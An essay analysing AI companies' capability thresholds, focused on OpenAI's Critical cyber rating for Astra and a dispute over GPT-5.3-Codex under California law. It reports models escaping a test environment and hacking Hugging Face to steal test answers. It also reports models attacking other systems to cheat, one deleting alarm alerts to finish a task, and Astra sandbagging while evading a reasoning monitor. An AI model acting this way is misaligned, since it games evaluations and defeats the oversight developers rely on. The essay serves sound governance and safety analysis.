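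The weakness of this argument is that a company can usually rewrite its own rule. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recounts how Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic substantially revised the policy on 24 February 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the result as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He had similarly complained that OpenAI's framework did not bind the company against future pressure to release.

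A fixed rule still helps, because a company has to change it openly or break it, and critics can notice either. But the benefit is modest if nobody can make the company comply. The Carnegie Endowment warned against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and saw them as a way to develop rules that governments could later enforce. This has partly happened, and GovAI notes that company frameworks provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The argument from commercial pressure is much stronger when someone other than the developer can enforce the threshold.

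### When rivals offer the same ability

Companies have another reason to doubt single-capability triggers, known as the marginal-risk objection. If a rival already sells a model that gives novices the same help, holding back a second model may prevent very little harm. This objection has some merit. Raman and colleagues recommend judging an increase in risk against an appropriate base case, and a base case that ignores what attackers can already get would overstate the risk added by one more release.

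This calculation becomes a problem when every company makes it. Suppose five companies each have a model that could help a novice build a weapon, and the chance of a catastrophic attack is 10% as long as at least one of the models is easy to misuse. If none of the models has safeguards, each company can truthfully say that adding them to its own would leave the risk at 10%. Each company's marginal contribution is therefore zero, even though the five companies together create the whole risk.

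In practice, the contributions would rarely be zero. An attacker who can't get past one model's filters may succeed with another. One company may also withdraw or fix its model while another leaves its own available. A rival's release is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, especially if the new model is somewhat more capable.

The better response to the marginal-risk objection is to keep the trigger and debate what it should require. Under OpenAI's policy, the company may change its safeguards in response to a rival's unprotected model, after a public announcement, but may not change the High rating. Anthropic's risk reports could serve a similar purpose. As Mowshowitz describes them, they should be candid about a model's absolute risk even when its marginal risk is small. The public then learns that a dangerous capability has spread, which a purely marginal assessment might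 conceal.

Shared rules would deal with the problem more directly. If every developer had to protect models above the same threshold, none could use an unprotected rival as an excuse. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that, until shared rules exist, voluntary commitments could include an escape clause for cases where a developer outside the system is close to building a more capable model. Such a clause reduces the disadvantage careful companies face, but it also makes the commitment weakest when competition is most intense.

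### When one capability is enough

A single capability is a good trigger when three conditions hold:

1. The route to harm needs no second dangerous capability from the model. People or ordinary tools can supply whatever else it requires.
2. The model's help is large relative to what people could do with existing tools.
3. The harm is severe and hard to reverse, so waiting to see what happens would be a bad plan.

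OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a capability cover most of this, but they don't require the capability to be enough to cause the harm by itself. OpenAI only has to find a plausible causal path from the capability to the harm, and that path might also depend on other abilities.

The table gives a rough judgment for four domains.

| Domain | No second capability needed? | Large help? | Severe and hard to reverse? |
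|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes, if novices can succeed | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Usually, if the threshold is high enough | Yes, if the threshold is high enough | Sometimes |
| Persuasion | Usually | Uncertain | Probably only at extreme levels |
| Automated AI research | No, but it could create the others | Yes | Possibly |

Biology meets all three conditions if the threshold actually measures whether novices can succeed. The possible harm is enormous. The Carnegie Endowment cites estimates that Covid-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and would cost $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024. Chemical weapons are a weaker case because they can't spread from person to person, and OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because of how severe the harm could be.

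Whether cyberattack capability alone is enough depends largely on where the company sets the threshold. A model that only finds software flaws still needs someone to choose targets and run the operation, although a criminal group or a government could do that. There is much less doubt at OpenAI's Critical level, where OpenAI describes a model that can discover new vulnerabilities in many hardened systems and turn them into working attacks without human direction. This threshold covers one domain, but its definition already includes a good deal of autonomy.

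The severity of cyber harm is less certain. In 2024, Karnofsky found that estimated damage from major attacks reached tens of billions of dollars in some years, but many years had no such attacks and the trend seemed to be downward. He thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker than for some other risks. Victims can often restore their systems, but they can't undo a foreign government's theft of secrets. The breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, for instance, arguably did its worst damage by harming American covert operations in China. A single trigger makes sense for models that could cause attacks of that kind at scale, but much less sense for models with routine hacking skill.

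By contrast, a model might be excellent at fraud and the losses could be large, but Karnofsky expected early incidents to push banks to spend more on detection, possibly using the same AI, before the damage became catastrophic. The Carnegie Endowment likewise thought if-then commitments were poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents. Such harms may need monitoring and a quick response more than a threshold set years earlier.

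OpenAI's 2025 decision to stop tracking persuasion rests on similar reasoning. Mowshowitz could find only one of OpenAI's criteria that explained the decision, the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. He accepted the purpose of that rule, since society can often cope with a problem that develops slowly. But he argued that persuasion could be hard to stop once it had started, because the people who needed to stop it might already have been persuaded not to. A sufficiently persuasive model might also convince its testers that it wasn't very persuasive.

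This argument is good for extreme persuasion but weak for ordinary influence campaigns, because rivals, journalists and voters can notice and answer them. Persuasion is also easier to measure than it might seem. Karnofsky proposed having experts use a model to change people's views, then comparing the cost per changed vote with that of television advertising or canvassing. Volunteers assigned at random to one method or the other could provide the data.

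It is harder to say what a company should do if the model does well. Restricting political persuasion might leave the best tools to people willing to break the rules or steal the weights. Karnofsky thought that letting everyone use the model might sometimes be the best protection, although that could make it easier to turn wealth into political power. A persuasion threshold could reasonably trigger an investigation, but unlike a biology threshold, it does not point to a particular safeguard.

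OpenAI was therefore right not to treat moderate persuasive skill like skill at making weapons, but it went too far in dropping the extreme level as well. It could have kept that level as a reason for further research, as it did for nuclear weapons. OpenAI (2026) said in its legal framework, published on 28 May, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but the Preparedness Framework still has no threshold for persuasion.

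Automated AI research seems to fail the condition that no second capability is needed, because the harm would come through what the research produces. It could produce models that are better at designing weapons or hacking, or new training methods that make models more likely to pursue goals of their own. Karnofsky also worried that a lead of a few months could turn into an enormous advantage for one company or country.

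There is a strong case for acting on this capability alone, because waiting for the other dangers could use up the time needed to prepare for them. One of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level is whether a model can produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, such as four weeks, and sustain that pace for several months. Mowshowitz calculated that at least three generations would pass before anyone could confirm that the threshold had been crossed, and probably four or more because each new model would speed up the next. OpenAI also has an earlier indicator, a research agent better than any human scientist, but he thought this threshold was also very high.

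The obligations should reflect this indirect route. Blocking dangerous questions would do little when a model's main users are the company's own researchers. It matters more to protect the weights, since a government that stole such a model could use it to catch up quickly, and to have ways to detect misaligned behaviour before research accelerates. A single trigger for automated research gives time to prepare for harms that later models might cause, whereas one for biology responds to a harm that the model could already help someone cause.

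## What happened when a model crossed the highest cyber threshold?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which became the fullest test so far of a single-capability trigger. OpenAI rated Astra High in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, so its cyber capability alone created the extra obligations. A rule requiring Critical ratings in two domains would have added no safeguards beyond those OpenAI already used for High models.

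OpenAI slowed its research, spent heavily on monitoring and limited who could use the model's best hacking skills. But other OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems a few weeks earlier. Some of these measures were a response to that incident, so the case is weaker evidence for the threshold than it first appears.

### What counts as Critical

A model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with no help from a person, it can build working zero-day exploits of "all severity levels" against many important real-world systems that are "hardened". A zero-day exploit is a way to attack software through a flaw its makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system has strong protections. The second condition is that the model can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only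 a broad goal.

OpenAI set the threshold there because one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. At this level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. The definition gives no number for "many" and no test for "hardened". People were arguing about what it covered before OpenAI announced any results for Astra.

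### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and rated High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

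Several outside experts thought this met the definition of Critical. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*… (Nolan, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI says it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had crossed the threshold. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog, agreed on a plain reading, because the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer the question, but said it was conducting a thorough review and would publish what it learned.

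Johnson also saw a possible defense for OpenAI. The phrase "all severity levels" could require the most serious kind of exploit, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system, and it was unclear whether the models had used one.

That defence works only against the first condition. The second has no severity requirement, and models that attack a real company in pursuit of a test score come close to meeting it. Still, one breach doesn't prove that the models can defeat hardened targets in general, and outsiders knew little about how well defended Hugging Face was.

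Later evidence suggests that OpenAI was right to rate GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a simulated corporate network to test whether models can mount novel attacks on a hardened target. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), Sol failed every run, whereas Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth. OpenAI's rating of the unreleased model is harder to assess because that model was more capable than Sol. When OpenAI later called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, it did not explain why the unreleased model fell short.

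OpenAI also said, based on tests it ran afterwards, that its production safeguards would have prevented the breach. It had switched those safeguards off as part of its testing procedure, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI's claim is relevant to how much risk customers faced, but not to whether the models had crossed a capability threshold, because OpenAI defines the threshold by what a model can do without safeguards.

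### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that after a few days of tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security controls, began monitoring all of the model's agentic uses for risky actions, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test it. This precautionary activation was consistent with OpenAI's framework, under which the company starts preparing safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold.

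On 18 August, OpenAI described a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

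### How good was the evidence?

Astra's most striking result, a 100% score on ExploitBench, was also one of its least informative. The test requires a model to turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Because the flaws were public, some may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI acknowledged that the score might be inflated for this reason. The test also gives the model each flaw's description and patch, so it measures only the ability to exploit flaws, while the first condition for a Critical model also requires the ability to find them.

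OpenAI therefore built a newer version of the test with 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra produced working attacks far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating much less text. It also discovered and used two zero-day flaws.

The expert assessment was closer to the threshold's wording. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts then realised that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user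 account in under 12 hours, which is the kind of exploit Johnson had said might be missing in July.

An outside security lab, Irregular, was less sure that Astra could defeat the strongest defences. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-day flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

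The evidence that the model had reached Critical was good if "hardened" means having the protections that ordinary users of a major browser or operating system have, but weak if it means having the best available defences. OpenAI was right to use the first meaning, because a model that can break into widely used software could do enormous damage even if it can't break into a few exceptionally secure systems.

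The evidence for the second condition became much stronger after release. Astra's 11 completed runs on AISI's network test its ability to carry out a whole attack more directly than any exploit benchmark does. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed all 12 runs with safeguards off. These results make it unlikely that the September designation was a false alarm.

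### What compliance cost

Astra's rating affected OpenAI's own researchers first. On 18 August, a significant number of projects involving Astra or cyber research were still paused while OpenAI moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a total figure.

OpenAI gave figures only for monitoring. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. If they detect something suspicious, more powerful systems examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system raising a concern. If the alert is serious and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is mistaken, they are expected to pause the work.

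Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power OpenAI uses to run the monitored models, though the overhead varies a lot between tasks.

OpenAI warned that its safeguards would also affect customers, sometimes slowing or stopping legitimate work, including long-running tasks unrelated to security. Someone using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, might be able to review the action and continue, but a task run by software connected directly to the model would stop.

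Security professionals lost the most because they needed the skills OpenAI was restricting. A defender often has to build a small working exploit to prove that a flaw is real and worth fixing. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed only 2.4% of such requests with its default safeguards, but 92% for users of Daybreak Blue, an access programme for vetted defenders. At launch, OpenAI limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to open Daybreak Blue afterwards, which left legitimate defenders outside those groups with a much less useful tool.

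Whether this was worth it depends on how many attackers the restrictions stopped. Nobody can observe that directly, but tests give some indication. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests designed to get around its safety training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside firms looked for a serious way past the full set of safeguards, and none found one in the time they had.

The monitoring, one of the most expensive safeguards, looks less reliable for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker model before it. OpenAI instructed Astra to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide what it was doing. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of these cases, compared with nearly all for Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, it probably could not catch this reliably. However, OpenAI had seen this evasion mainly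 when it told the model to evade, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions.

### What the threshold caused

OpenAI's accounts make it hard to tell how much of this was due to the threshold. On 18 August it cited both the breach and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down, and told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 1 September it said the two-week training pause had followed the breach and was meant to strengthen the company's research systems. Neither account gives exact dates for the pause.

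The table shows the most likely cause of each measure.

| Measure | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Immediate pause for models in research systems that could run code or use tools with internet access | The breach |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Mostly the breach |
| Monitoring of tool use in training and tests, for models at Sol's level or above | Mostly the breach |
| Monitoring of all tool use by Astra, including ordinary internal use | The threshold |
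| Strictest security for Astra, with non-compliant work paused | The threshold |
| Hold on the largest training run until 28 August | Probably both |
| Limited access to advanced cyber functions at release | The threshold |

OpenAI was already slowing its research before it had any finding about Astra to announce. At a security conference earlier that week, a member of its technical staff said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The breach would probably have led to a pause even without a cyber threshold. Forlini reports that experts put the computing cost of investigating the breach at $4 million to $15 million, but that also should not count as a cost of the threshold.

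Anthropic offers a rough comparison. Its policy has no cyber threshold, and its models also gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, after the company accidentally gave them internet access. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need for a pause on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The two companies might have responded differently even with identical policies, because OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment and Anthropic's had not.

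The threshold's clearest effect was on Astra itself. Because of the rating, OpenAI monitored every use of Astra with tools, even uses unrelated to hacking, and delayed the release while it tested its defences against misuse. The breach alone gave OpenAI little reason to single Astra out, since OpenAI said publicly that the model was not involved.

### Did OpenAI halt?

OpenAI did not halt if "halt further development" means stopping all work to make the model more capable. It paused the Astra projects that fell short of its new controls and let the others continue. Smaller training runs went ahead, and the largest one restarted four days before OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Axios wrote in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

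OpenAI can point to the rest of the sentence, which requires a halt only until the company has *specified* adequate standards. OpenAI announced stricter controls on the same day it first warned that Astra might be Critical, and by the time it was sure, it had the safeguards it considered sufficient. A complete stop could also have interrupted the safety research needed to decide whether Astra could be released, which is why OpenAI moved safety and alignment projects into the new secure environments first.

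OpenAI probably complied with the policy's narrow wording but not with the promise most readers would have taken from it. Forlini and Nolan both describe the policy as a commitment to pause development at this level. Such a commitment constrains a company very little if it can end the pause by announcing new standards on the day it finds the danger, especially when outsiders have no published Critical standard to compare them with.

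Another problem is that OpenAI decides when a model is officially Critical. Under the same rule, a less careful company could continue development and delay the official finding until its safeguards were ready. In August, OpenAI instead acted on preliminary evidence and told the public. The framework partly requires this, since models that OpenAI *forecasts* will reach Critical also need extra safeguards during development. But a forecast does not clearly trigger the instruction to halt. The rule would be stronger if the halt began as soon as the company could not rule out the Critical level and ended only when the necessary controls were in place.

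Some critics of the industry were fairly positive. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a good sign and a possible guide for the future. She wanted companies to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than stop for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but warned that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify their models' alignment.

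### Why OpenAI wanted a broader approach

The Critical threshold could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. One of the models involved was rated only High. The breach also happened during testing, whereas most of the safeguards in OpenAI's framework were designed for release or large-scale internal use. In February, experts had already questioned whether OpenAI was applying the internal safeguards to another High model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

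To find out whether a model can hack, OpenAI has to remove the safeguards that would make it refuse and give it tools and a difficult target. The model is most dangerous during these tests, before anyone knows which threshold it has crossed. Security during tests therefore has to be good enough for the rating the model might receive. Before the breach, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which a model could use tools.

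A capability rating also leaves out how a model tends to behave. OpenAI built a test, based on the breach, in which a model faces a very hard hacking task and can cheat by attacking nearby systems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra is more capable and therefore more dangerous if a criminal has access to it, but the test suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol is more likely to attack someone on its own initiative.

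This does not show that Astra is safe. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to its safety report that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliable behaviour in other settings, partly because models can recognise when they are being tested. But a policy that considers only capability would treat two equally skilled models the same, even if one regularly broke its instructions. This concern is more than theoretical, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

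OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its framework, and the rewrite it promised in August is meant to provide one.

### Who can use these skills now

OpenAI has kept the Critical rating and uses it largely to decide who gets access. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels of access for vetted users. Daybreak Blue is meant for most defenders and covers work such as finding flaws, analysing malicious software and checking patches. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity, which customers can use for authorised test attacks.

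On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra specialised for finding software flaws and also rated Critical. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that an early search of Firefox found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, its maker, rated high severity. Initially, only selected Daybreak Red customers could use the model, and by default, requests sent directly from their software had to come from approved networks. OpenAI planned to include the rest of Daybreak Red within weeks and was opening Astra to more organisations and individual researchers through Daybreak Blue.

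OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only systems that a researcher has authorised. In a test full of easy but forbidden targets, the model went beyond what was authorised in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, which was rated only High. When OpenAI added explicit safety instructions, it saw no violations.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed less than two weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, includes another set of tests for the Critical cyber level. The model achieved its perfect record on AISI's network with safeguards off, so an ordinary customer should not get the same help, provided the safeguards hold and OpenAI vets its customers well. In August, a possible Critical rating was a reason to delay a model, but by November OpenAI was deliberately training a model to be better at the skill that had earned the rating and selling it to approved customers.

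## Should some obligations wait for two capabilities together?

OpenAI vets the customers who use its best hacking models, which protects against misuse by people but not against a model that acts against its own developer. A model may need more than hacking skill to cause that kind of harm, so a company could reasonably wait for a second capability before requiring safeguards against it. In February 2026, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether OpenAI's policy required a second capability before such safeguards applied.

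### When nobody helps the model

A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's network chooses the target, restarts the model when it gets stuck and decides what to do with the stolen data. A model acting against its developer gets no such help, so it needs two capabilities together. It has to get past the software that confines and monitors it, and it has to keep working towards a goal for hours or days, recovering from its own mistakes without anyone noticing. A model that is good at hacking but loses track of its plan after 20 minutes would probably fail, as would a persistent model that can't escape its test environment. The model would also need some tendency to disobey, which is a behaviour rather than an ability.

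OpenAI calls this persistence Long-range Autonomy, one of its five Research Categories. It defines the term as the ability to carry out a sequence of actions long enough to cause a High-level harm, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing it. This includes deceiving people when the plan requires it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives an example of how hacking skill can defeat oversight. In one exercise, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had to attack a simulated network without setting off too many alarms. It set off too many, so the system stopped it from finishing. The model then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model tried similar tricks and failed. Evading detection was part of the assignment, so this doesn't show that the model would do it without being told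 to. But a model with the same skill and a goal of its own could delete the records its developer relies on.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but the model was the first to pass all three tests OpenAI used as warning signs. OpenAI therefore could not rule out High capability and applied the safeguards as a precaution.

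Most of those safeguards, such as refusals, automated monitoring of conversations and identity checks for people who often used the riskiest functions, were meant to stop malicious users. OpenAI had less protection against a model misbehaving inside the company. It had monitored its own staff's use of Codex for five months, but the monitoring ran separately from the work and could not stop a harmful action. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which it argues that its protections are sufficient.

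In the system card, OpenAI also said it had "recently realized" that the wording of its Preparedness Framework was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every model rated High in cyber needed misalignment safeguards when used internally. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy.

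*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own policy and therefore California law. The group argued that the model's High cyber rating was enough to require the safeguards. It added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an older and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

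OpenAI replied that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests, and that the company's internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored the California law, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

### What the framework requires

Four passages matter, and they don't all point the same way.

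| Passage | Wording | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cyber capability | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", for large-scale internal use | Cyber alone |
| Risk from High cyber capability | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its management of all other risks | Cyber and autonomy |
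| Potential response to Long-range Autonomy | A misalignment safeguards report for a model with "High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories" | Disputable |
| Appendix on misaligned models | "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one way to show that the risk is low enough | Cyber alone |

The phrase OpenAI relied on appears in the column of its framework that explains the danger. The next column sets out the required safeguards without that condition. OpenAI's best argument is that the safeguards are meant to address the danger described beside them, so if that danger requires autonomy, a model without autonomy doesn't need them.

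The Long-range Autonomy row is harder to interpret. The more natural reading is that it calls for a misalignment report when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category, because the row lists what OpenAI might do about a model with long-range autonomy. Read by itself, the row calls for a report whenever a model is rated High, even in biology. That reading would have covered earlier GPT-5 models and goes further than the Midas Project's complaint.

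On this second reading, OpenAI did think of autonomy as an extra condition in some cases. But if autonomy plus any High rating already leads to a misalignment report, the separate cyber requirement adds little unless it applies without autonomy. OpenAI could answer that the report is otherwise only a "potential response" and the cyber requirement makes it compulsory.

The appendix is the strongest evidence against OpenAI's reading. It lists five arguments OpenAI can use to show it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model. One is that the model can't act autonomously, and the suggested evidence is tests for long-range autonomy. If the requirement applied only to models that had this autonomy, that argument could never succeed. The wording makes sense if a High cyber rating triggers the requirement and OpenAI can then meet it by showing that the model lacks autonomy.

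The text supports the Midas Project's reading, though less clearly than some critics thought. Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, agreed with Calvin that the passage was unambiguous. But ten months before the dispute, AI Lab Watch had said that the misalignment safeguards were only "probably" required for High cyber models and might also depend on autonomy. Since the confusion already existed then, OpenAI did not invent it to defend a release, though it had plenty of time to clarify the text.

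The main practical difference is that OpenAI's reading requires nothing until someone has evidence of autonomy, whereas the other reading requires OpenAI to show that autonomy is absent.

### Could OpenAI rule out autonomy?

OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes such as Terminal-Bench, which measures how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 64% for its predecessor. Without a threshold, there was no way to tell what score would count as long-range autonomy.

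Other evidence was mixed. In simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But when the security lab Irregular gave it a set of multi-stage attacks that required planning and recovery from errors, it solved none.

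The two conditions also overlap. A model can qualify as High in cyber by automating whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. A model that can automate whole attacks therefore already has most of the required autonomy, and OpenAI had said it could not rule out the ability to automate such attacks.

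OpenAI therefore treated uncertainty about hacking as a reason to apply safeguards, but uncertainty about autonomy as a reason not to. Mowshowitz praised the first decision and argued that the same standard should apply to autonomy. He was right, because a company that lacks a good test for one half of a combined trigger shouldn't be able to treat that half as unmet.

OpenAI had some evidence that the model was well behaved. Its internal monitoring suggested a low tendency towards misalignment, and the testing organisation Apollo Research found low rates of covert deception. But Apollo also found that the model was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research when told to. It warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model *can't* do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was of that kind.

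### How SB 53 gives the wording legal weight

Before 2026, a company that broke its safety policy mainly risked bad publicity. California's Senate Bill 53 changed this on 1 January. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* explains that large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Nolan, they must also follow it and may not make misleading statements about whether they do. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, which might reach millions of dollars.

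Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a law firm's guide, notes that the California law creates no new liability for harms caused by AI. A developer could still owe a penalty for ignoring its own framework, even if its AI harmed nobody. Using GPT-5.3-Codex widely inside OpenAI without the company's misalignment safeguards could be a violation if High cyber capability alone required them, but not if the requirement also depended on autonomy and the model had none.

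The law leaves developers to write these conditions themselves. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) welcomed this flexibility, which lets companies improve their methods without waiting for new legislation. But the flexibility also rewards them for promising less. Mowshowitz pointed out that the law could punish OpenAI for making a good commitment and for being honest about not meeting it. A rival with no cyber threshold could release the same model without facing this legal question. A company can easily reduce its legal risk by adding conditions that must all be met before an obligation applies, because each extra condition gives it another defence.

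Mowshowitz also thought the possible fines were too small to delay a release by even a day. He thought it was more valuable that critics could say OpenAI appeared to have broken the law, which is much easier to explain than a breach of a voluntary policy.

The complaint does not appear to have led to any public ruling or penalty. In February, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the Midas Project repeated its challenge. Nolan reports that the group's founder asked where the safeguards were and thought the model clearly had long-range autonomy, because the models involved had reportedly operated independently for days.

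By then the legal position had changed. On 28 May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which omits the disputed requirement, and designated it as the company's framework under SB 53. OpenAI said its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires, so breaking the older framework might now have fewer legal consequences. A lawyer could still argue that the two are connected, because OpenAI wrote that together they "describe OpenAI's practices". In February, OpenAI had promised to clarify the older framework in future versions, but it has not yet published one.

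In August, OpenAI asked California to broaden SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). This is a stronger position than it took in February. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that the rule's costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

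### Three other combined designs

OpenAI's legal framework combines two conditions in its tiers for loss of control, which the company calls exploratory. A model reaches the second tier if it can both match an expert human on complex, sustained tasks and reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. Evasion is a sensible second condition if a monitor would catch a visible attack in time to stop it, but it is less reassuring if the monitor can't stop the attack, as was true of OpenAI's internal monitoring of Codex in February.

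Google DeepMind's 2025 framework took a related approach with two levels of "instrumental reasoning", its term for the reasoning a model might use to pursue hidden goals. Both levels combined situational awareness (understanding the setting the model is running in) with stealth (the ability to get around oversight). A model reached the first level when it had enough of both that Google could not rule out the model seriously undermining human control without further safeguards. At the second level, Google could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs. Google's current framework puts misalignment at a lower and less demanding level than its Critical Capability Levels.

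The phrase "cannot rule out" makes precaution part of the threshold. Without a good test, Google could not claim that the model was below the level. OpenAI's combined trigger, as the company explained it in February, lacked this protection.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends on a model's abilities, how heavily people rely on it, and what it has access to. The same model could be below the threshold as a chatbot with no access to company data, but above it when running the company's servers.

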